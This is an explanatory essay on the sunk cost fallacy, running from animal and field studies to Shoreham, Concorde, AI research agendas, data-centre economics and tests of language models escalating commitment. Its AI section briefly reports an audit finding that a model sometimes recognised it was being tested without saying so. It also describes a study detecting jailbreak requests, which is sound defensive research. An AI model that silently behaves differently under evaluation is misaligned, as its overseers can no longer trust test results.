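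In 1999, Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton claimed that animals and young children commit the fallacy less than adults do. They found no clear case of it in animals, and suggested that adults had learned a rule against waste and were applying it too widely. Later experiments suggest that the claim about animals was too strong. In *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* (2020), Watzek and Brosnan trained monkeys to follow a moving target with a joystick. The monkeys would have done the least work per reward by giving up if none came after one second, but they often carried on to the end, and rhesus monkeys were especially likely to do so. Zentall reports similar persistence in pigeons, even when the results of continuing and switching were clear.

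The monkeys' persistence was a mistake, but it could come from a habit of finishing what they start, regardless of how much effort they had already spent. Watzek and Brosnan did find that monkeys were more likely to finish the longer they had followed the target, but this comparison has the same problem as the waiting task, because the less motivated monkeys had had more chances to drop out by then.

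### Auctions, athletes, cars and companies

Ned Augenblick's study of penny auctions (2016) is among the largest field studies of the fallacy. In a penny auction, each bid costs a nonrefundable fee, raises the price slightly and extends a countdown. The last bidder wins the right to buy the item at the final price. Augenblick showed that if bidders were rational, each bid would earn the bidder nothing on average, and the auctioneer would break even. Across about 166,000 auctions, the auctioneer's average profit margin was over 50%.

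To explain this, Augenblick added sunk costs to the model. If people become more reluctant to leave as they spend more, auctions should last longer than the standard model predicts, and the gap should grow as the number of bids rises. The data fitted this prediction. But bidders chose how much to spend, so those still bidding late in an auction may want the item more, enjoy gambling or overrate their chances. In 2013, Brennan Platt, Joseph Price and Henry Tappen found that a slight taste for risk could explain much of the behaviour in such auctions. The 50% margin therefore includes overbidding from every cause, and the share due to sunk costs could be much smaller.

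Barry Staw and Ha Hoang (1995) studied professional basketball, where teams take turns picking new players in an annual draft. A team that uses an early pick pays a high salary and gives up the other players it could have chosen. They followed players drafted in the first two rounds from 1980 to 1986, and adjusted for performance, injuries, position and trades. Each place further down the draft reduced a player's playing time by as much as 23 minutes a season, and first-round picks stayed in the league about 3.3 years longer than second-round picks.

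The study's weakness is that a few statistics capture only part of a player's worth. Teams also know what their scouts saw, and a young player who was an early pick may still have more potential than his record suggests. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Roberto Weber re-examined the result, taking account of such rational explanations, including experts' ratings of players before the draft. They still found an effect, but it was smaller and statistically weaker. Part of the effect that Staw and Hoang had attributed to sunk costs therefore probably arose because teams had picked better players earlier. The same may be true of part of the remaining effect, because outsiders can't measure everything a coach knows.

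A better test would compare people who paid different prices for the same thing, for reasons unrelated to its value. Teck-Hua Ho, Ivan Png and Sadat Reza looked for such differences in Singapore, where anyone who buys a car must also buy a government certificate to own it. The government auctions a limited number of certificates, so the price can change greatly while the cars stay the same. Owners who give up a car early get some of their money back, so only the rest is sunk.

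Ho and colleagues found that owners with higher sunk costs drove more, but that the difference faded over time. They estimated that the rise in sunk costs between 2009 and 2013 increased driving in the first years of ownership by less than a tenth. The fading is consistent with the theatre experiment, in which price mattered only in the first half of the season. However, even an unrelated change in price can affect who buys a car. When certificates are expensive, people who would drive little may not buy one, which leaves owners who would have driven more anyway.

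Marius Guenzel's *In Too Deep* avoids this difficulty because the price changes after the buyer has committed. Guenzel studied acquisitions in which one company agrees to pay for another with a fixed number of its own shares. Months can pass between the agreement and completion. If the stock market rises in that time, the buyer pays more in dollars for the same business, but it can't reconsider the deal because of the new price.

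Companies that paid more because of these market movements were less likely to sell the business they acquired later. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the change in cost reduced the rate of such sales by 8% to 9%. The effect was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the acquisition was still in charge, as one would expect if the reluctance to sell comes from the person who agreed to the price.

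The main remaining doubt is whether the market movement affected later decisions in some other way. A rising market might make managers more optimistic about the new business or reduce the pressure to sell it. A higher purchase price can also increase the reported loss if the company sells the business at a low price, and an executive might avoid that loss to protect a bonus or reputation. Even so, this is better evidence than the basketball or auction studies because the firms did not choose how much extra they paid.

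### Shoreham

The most famous stories about sunk costs are about large projects, none of which has a comparison group. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island is among the most closely studied. The Long Island Lighting Company announced it in April 1966 at an estimated cost of $65 million, according to the local broadcaster News 12, or $75 million, according to *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993). According to a letter to Newsday, the plant was due to open by 1973, but the company enlarged it and also planned plants elsewhere, which caused delays and raised costs.

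The company finished building Shoreham in 1984. By 1988 the plant had cost $5.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*, and the New York State Comptroller reports that the company later put the total at $5.6 billion. Consumer prices roughly tripled between 1966 and 1984, so even after adjusting for inflation, the plant cost more than twenty times the first estimate.

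Ross and Staw found that the case supported a model in which the reasons for persisting change over time. Early on, the expected returns matter most. As bad news arrives, managers' public commitments and their need to justify themselves become more important. Eventually the project becomes so much a part of the organisation that giving it up threatens the organisation itself.

The company also had a financial reason to open the plant. American regulators usually let a utility charge its customers for a plant that serves them, but they may refuse if the utility abandons the plant. Opening Shoreham was therefore a way to recover billions that the company would otherwise lose. This means that much of the construction money was not a sunk cost for the company, although all of it was for Long Island as a whole.

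By the early 1980s, the main obstacle had shifted from construction to getting permission to run the plant. In 1983, the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that the county could not be safely evacuated in an accident. The plant also had trouble with its emergency diesel generators and never ran above 5% power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham*. With the plant built, seeking permission to run it would cost little more compared with what the company stood to recover.

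A deal with New York State, which had threatened to take the company over, ended the project. In May 1988, the company agreed to give up the plant for $1 and pay more than $400 million to dismantle it. In return, it would get guaranteed rate increases of 5% in each of the next three years. Governor Mario Cuomo and the company reached the final settlement in 1989. The past spending hadn't changed, but the company now had a way to survive without opening the plant. Its decision to give up the plant fits the decision rule well, though it doesn't show that the managers had judged the project soundly in the 1970s, when they could still have avoided most of the cost.

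### Politics, contracts and low remaining costs

Politicians sometimes defend projects by pointing to money already spent. In November 1981, Congress was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project in the American South. Arkes and Blumer quote Senator Denton, who called ending it after $1.1 billion of investment "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Senator Sasser said stopping would be "a serious waste of funds already invested".

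The senators chose these arguments to persuade people, and their own reasons may have been different. Denton represented Alabama, which would gain from the waterway while taxpayers across the country paid for it. Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that the senators may have had other motives, but argue that they must have thought sunk costs were their most compelling public argument.

Contracts may explain more of the decision to continue Concorde than the term "Concorde fallacy" suggests. Britain and France agreed to build the airliner under a 1962 treaty that had no provision for either side to withdraw. When a new British government considered cancelling in 1964, it risked a French claim for damages. Such a claim is a future cost of stopping, so it belongs in the decision even if nobody expects the aircraft to make money.

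Ross and Staw had earlier studied Expo 86, a world's fair in Vancouver, as a model case of escalation. The expected deficit rose from about 6 million Canadian dollars in 1978 to more than 300 million in 1985, but the provincial government went ahead. It had invited other countries and promised its voters a fair, and cancelling would have hurt it politically and still left it with construction bills to pay.

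During the Vietnam War, some people argued that leaving before victory would waste the lives already lost. But American leaders also feared that withdrawal would damage their country's reputation and their own. In 1965, George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned President Johnson that after heavy casualties the United States would be unable to stop without national humiliation. Continuing a war to avoid humiliation is not an example of the sunk cost fallacy, though it may be a poor reason to fight. The writer Gwern suggests that the more basic question is why American leaders thought Vietnam was so important and were so afraid of looking weak.

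Another rival explanation is that a project costs little to finish, a situation its supporters can create deliberately. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed, reasoning that nobody would stop the industry once it had a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground. They present this as a plan to exploit irrational thinking, but it could also work on rational officials, because a nearly finished plant costs little to complete.

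A project can cost far more than it is worth even if no one makes a mistake at any stage. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, built a project model that produces escalation without decision errors. Suppose a firm expects to finish a project worth 3 million by spending another 2 million. It spends the money, finds an unforeseen fault and again expects to need 2 million. Continuing is right both times on those estimates, but the firm ends up spending 4 million on a project worth 3 million.

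### Choosing cases by their failure

Even a perfect account of one disaster could not show how common the fallacy is. Suppose 100 firms each faced the invented project with a 30% chance of success and 1 million left to spend. All of them would be right to finish, and about 70 would fail. A collection of histories of failed projects would then include about 70 firms that kept spending until the end and lost everything, though none of them was wrong to continue.

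Nuclear power offers a useful check because so many owners gave up. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Cheap dreams, expensive realities*, half of the first generation of American nuclear plants were abandoned during construction. The trade magazine POWER (2018) lists several on which the owners had already spent heavily:

| Project | Year | Spent before the owner stopped |
|---|---|---|
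| Zimmer 1 | 1984 | $1.6 billion |
| Marble Hill 1 and 2 | 1985 | $2.5 billion |
| Midland 1 and 2 | 1986 | $4 billion |
| Bellefonte 1 and 2 | 1988 | $6 billion |

The Zimmer nuclear plant was 97% complete when its owner decided to convert it to a coal plant, which saved some of the investment. By contrast, students in the radar plane experiment overwhelmingly chose to finish a project that was only 90% complete.

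Past failures can also make experts less willing to continue a project. Baliga and Ely, in *Mnemonomics* (2011), describe a study in which geologists considered an oil project after one to four dry wells. The geologists were less willing to continue after more dry wells. They seem to have treated each one as evidence against finding oil there.

The owners who abandoned nuclear plants may not have been good at ignoring sunk costs. Marble Hill's owner stopped during a cash emergency and might have continued with more money. Some of the others may have stopped years too late. To estimate how often the fallacy occurs, a researcher would need to study every plant that ran into trouble, including those that eventually opened, and find out what each owner expected at the time to gain or lose by finishing and by stopping.

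## AI research agendas, AI spending and AI agents

Anyone who accuses an AI project's backers of the sunk cost fallacy has to show that the project is failing, that they are continuing partly because of past spending, and that this is a bad reason. Persistence alone shows none of this, since a lab may keep funding a disappointing project because the last stage is cheap or because every alternative looks worse. The best evidence is what people wrote when they decided. Three AI research groups published their reasons for changing course.

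### Research agendas that their own authors dropped

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI that would not rely on today's machine learning methods. By December 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it their main focus.

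Soares did not know whether the team had done the work badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. The decision didn't depend on the answer, because MIRI thought such slow work was very unlikely to succeed before advanced AI arrived. Some staff still hoped to rescue the project and kept trying. But MIRI argued from opportunity cost that a rescue would take time away from looking for a better plan. It had none ready and was just as pessimistic about most other groups' proposals, so it stopped the work to look for one.

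This explanation doesn't rely on the three years already spent. Those years may still have influenced MIRI, since a team reluctant to quit might also have described its results in 2019 as steady but disappointing. The published record shows good reasons for stopping, but it can't show whether MIRI should have stopped a year earlier.

MIRI then made a larger change, putting policy and public communication ahead of research in its 2024 strategy update. It had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, while the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. Under the decision rule, a project with poor prospects can still be the right choice if the alternatives are worse.

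One staff member, Lisa, dissented in a footnote, arguing that in the medium to long term research was what MIRI did best compared with other organisations. This argument is about what the researchers' skills could still produce, though it can sound like an appeal to past investment. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) was still supporting some alignment work, although it now believed that a catastrophe was extremely likely without an international government effort to suspend the most advanced AI research.

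Google DeepMind changed course partly because of a direct test. A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers that people can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a mixture of a few features, ideally with one feature for each human concept. DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, spent much of 2024 on this method. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether it could do anything useful that simpler methods could not.

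The team chose the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. Some requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to get round a model's safeguards, and the final test used jailbreaks that were not in the training examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's internal numbers, scored above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used only a few of the autoencoder's features did worse on the new examples, although the team had expected them to do better. The team also trained the autoencoders further on chat conversations, in case the original versions were at a disadvantage, and this narrowed the gap without closing it.

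The team said this result alone would not have justified the change. Other groups had also reported disappointing results. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that autoencoders sometimes beat simple methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simple methods brought no consistent improvement.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not have won DeepMind's test. He thought the result was more informative about the limits of interpretability in general than about autoencoders. The DeepMind team had also become less sure that a perfect autoencoder should win. The objection makes the test weaker evidence against autoencoders, but the team still had little evidence of the practical benefits that would have justified its investment.

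DeepMind did not abandon autoencoders entirely. They had proved useful for finding flaws in data. For example, one feature responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless requests in its training data included questions. The team also said it would return to the research if it saw an important and tractable direction, or progress on the method's main problems. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* introduced new autoencoders for a family of ten models, as a tool for other researchers. The team already knew how to make autoencoders and expected other people to use them, so the release was reasonable even if an outsider might see it as an inability to let go.

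The researchers' skills kept their value too. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, lists working with a model's internals and testing explanations of its behaviour among the skills that carried over to other safety problems. Marks and Subhash Kantamneni later worked on a different kind of autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One part turns a model's internal numbers into ordinary text, and another tries to recover the numbers from the text. Anthropic used the method when auditing its model Claude Opus 4.6, and found signs that the model had sometimes recognised a test without saying so.

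Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction to DeepMind's. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate why models misbehave. Both reasons make the nearer-term work more valuable, which is enough to justify a change even if the old agenda's prospects had stayed the same.

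### The danger of quitting too early

Interpretability may also offer an example of the opposite mistake. Researchers first tried to understand networks one neuron at a time, but many moved away from this because neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks save space by packing unrelated concepts together, and sparse autoencoders were meant to separate them.

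In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped to produce. Cammarata now works at the AI company Goodfire. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable.

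The two language model figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so much of the difference between them may come from the tools and definitions rather than the networks. Other researchers are also sceptical. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

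If Cammarata is right, researchers abandoned a promising approach because they had underestimated its chance of success. Mistakes of this kind are hard to discover because a project stops producing evidence once it ends, whereas a failing project that continues keeps producing evidence of its failure. Cammarata found the possible mistake only by retraining an old model.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a broader case for patience, arguing that people can almost never explain clearly in advance how the most important breakthroughs will change the world, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so. This is a good objection to requiring early practical benefits from every project. But Newton and Darwin were chosen as examples because they succeeded, and many people who pursued equally unclear ideas found nothing. The argument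 also applies to new projects, so it strengthens the case for the alternatives to an old agenda too.

A cheap test can be worth running even when finishing the project without it would lose money on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research agenda has a 10% chance of producing something worth 20 million, and that finishing it would cost 3 million. Finishing it without a test has an expected value of 2 million minus 3 million, or minus 1 million. Now suppose a test costing 0.5 million would show for certain whether the agenda will work. The team would then pay to finish only if the test succeeded, which has a 10% chance of happening and would gain them 17 million. Testing first therefore has an expected value of 1.7 million minus 0.5 million, or 1.2 million, which is better than either quitting now or finishing without a test.

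This works only if the test measures the right thing. Google DeepMind's team spent part of its time on autoencoders trying to make them reproduce a model's internal numbers more accurately. The error fell, but the team did not know how small it had to be for the method to become useful. The team later thought it would have made much faster progress if it had tested the autoencoders on practical tasks earlier.

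### Data centres and finished models

The same facts can justify using one data centre and not building another. Suppose a company has spent 10 billion on a data centre. For four years it will earn 0.5 billion a year more than it costs to run, and then it will be worthless. The company could sell it today for 1.5 billion. Another company is considering building an identical one.

| Decision | Future gain | Cost or sale price given up | Difference |
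|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running the existing data centre | 2 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Build a second one | 2 billion | 10 billion | −8 billion |

The table ignores discounting, which values later money less than money today. If each year's earnings arrive at the end of the year, selling is better at a discount rate above about 12.6%. Below that rate, the company should keep the data centre running, even though it will never recover the 10 billion. Continued operation is therefore not evidence that building the data centre was wise or that the company is committing the sunk cost fallacy.

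A company might have a half-built data centre that would bring in 2 billion once finished. If finishing it would cost another 3 billion, the company would lose a further 1 billion, so it should stop even if the unfinished site is worth nothing. If finishing it would cost only another 1 billion, the company would gain 1 billion, so it should continue unless it could sell the unfinished site for more than that.

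To justify a second data centre, earnings would have to reach 2.5 billion a year, five times those of the first. People who doubt the returns on AI spending and people who expect revenue to keep growing rapidly disagree about figures like this one. There is reason to raise the estimate for a new data centre if revenue and AI capabilities have grown faster than forecasters expected, and to lower it if customers are getting little from AI. Neither side needs to mention past spending, except as evidence of what the next data centre will cost and earn.

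The same reasoning applies to a finished AI model that its developer judges unsafe. Suppose training cost 2 billion, release would bring in 3 billion, and the developer expects the released model to do 5 billion of damage. Release is worth minus 2 billion and withholding is worth zero, so the developer should withhold the model. The answer would be the same whatever training had cost. The developer might still recover some value by studying the model or using it internally, but only if those uses are safe enough.

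The example is more complicated if the developer borrowed to train the model and may go bankrupt without the revenue. Bankruptcy is a future cost, so it belongs in the comparison, as did the billions that Shoreham's owner stood to lose. Damage to other people belongs in it too. If the developer would pay for little of that damage, releasing the model could be profitable for the company and harmful overall without anyone committing the sunk cost fallacy.

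A critic who accuses a developer of the sunk cost fallacy for releasing a risky model after expensive training therefore needs some evidence that the developer would have withheld the same model, with the same expected revenue and risks, if training had been cheap. An executive's statement that the company had spent too much to hold the model back would be such evidence, but a statement about future sales would not. A decision based on future sales might still be just as bad.

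### Language models as investors

AI systems increasingly decide how to continue a task, and they learned from text by people who show the sunk cost effect. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested whether a language model would escalate commitment in Staw's investment task. They used o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, since superseded by newer ones.

In the first study, the model split 20 million between two divisions of a company, as Staw's students had. Each average comes from 500 runs.

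| Who made the first investment | Given to that division after it did badly | Given to that division after it did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 4.65 million | 14.41 million |
| A predecessor | 5.18 million | 14.19 million |

Staw's students gave about 13 million to the failing division they had chosen. The model gave less than a quarter of the money to the failing division it had chosen, slightly less than it gave to one chosen by a predecessor. The study therefore found no escalation, but it doesn't show that the model invested well, because a struggling division may or may not deserve more money. A model that favours whichever division did better would produce much the same figures. The prompts also kept Staw's dates of 1967 and 1972, so the model may have recognised a well-known experiment.

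In the second study, the model advised an executive who had made the first investment. It never supported the executive's plan to reinvest in a failing division. But according to the reported figures, it supported moving money away from a failing division in only 12.6% of runs, and away from a successful one in 85.8%. Barkett and colleagues describe the model's behaviour in the first two studies as rational, but this advice is hard to reconcile with that description.

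The results changed when two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before investing. In every run, the first investment had gone badly. The pair escalated in 46.2% of 249 runs when one copy made the decision and the other only advised, and in 99.2% of 251 runs when the copies were equals.

Sunk costs may not explain this large difference. Two equals might settle on whichever option one of them mentions first, whether or not anyone has invested in it. Isolating the effect of past spending would have required equal pairs who faced the same choice with no earlier investment. How much money the pairs gave is also unclear. The paper repeats the escalation rates as average shares of the money, but those shares would produce an overall average of about 73%, not the 48.7% the paper reports.

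In the last study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. It gave that division an average of 68.95% of a 50 million budget, and at least 60% in nearly every run. But the role included stock options tied to the division, a divorce and a child's college fees, so the executive could favour the division out of self-interest, even if the company had never spent anything on it. The prompt also asked the model to think like a leader confronting sunk costs, which may have suggested the behaviour being tested.

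The four studies included 6,500 runs, but all used one model and a small number of prompts. More runs give a more precise estimate of how that model responds to those prompts, but little evidence of how another model would respond, or how the same model would respond in the middle of a real task.

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all older than the leading models of 2026. They grouped sunk cost questions with questions about three other errors of judgement, so their overall scores do not show the size of the sunk cost effect. A prompt warning the models against mental shortcuts made their answers to this group of questions less accurate. Directly changing the models' internal numbers reduced biased answers by 26% to 32% across all the kinds of bias tested. However, using this method against errors of judgement in Qwen lowered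 its scores on some other tests by up to 19 percentage points.

### A procedure for deciding whether to continue

The decision rule suggests four steps for a team that is unsure whether to go on.

1. **List what stopping would recover.** This includes equipment that the team could sell, staff who could move to other work, and data, tools and partial results that would still be useful elsewhere. The case for this step is arithmetic.

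2. **Estimate only future costs and gains.** The team should compare finishing the project with the best other use of the same money and time, and record its estimates so that it can check them later. This also follows from the arithmetic. Whether writing the comparison down makes people follow it is a separate question, and lessons about sunk costs seem to help people little.

3. **Ask what a newcomer would do.** The newcomer inherits the project's assets and findings but has spent nothing on it. The evidence that asking this changes decisions is weak, since managers who inherited a failing campaign in Barton's experiment were nearly as likely to continue it as those who had approved it. With AI agents, a company can run the test instead of imagining it, by giving a fresh copy of the agent the same files and findings without a record of the effort spent. If fresh copies regularly choose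 differently, something in the original agent's history is affecting its choice.

4. **Set a dated stopping rule.** The rule should name a result as well as a date, such as beating a simple classifier on new jailbreaks by the end of June. Google DeepMind's team tries to find out within two weeks whether an exploratory project is promising. It recommends fixing the limit in advance, reviewing the project with someone who doesn't work on it, and allowing at most one extension, also with a fixed limit. This is advice from experience, and the team presents no comparison of projects with and without such limits. It also describes an exception, a project supervised by Lindsey that spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding a pattern inside a model linked to its role as an assistant. The right limit therefore depends on how long a good project in that field usually takes to show its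 first useful result.
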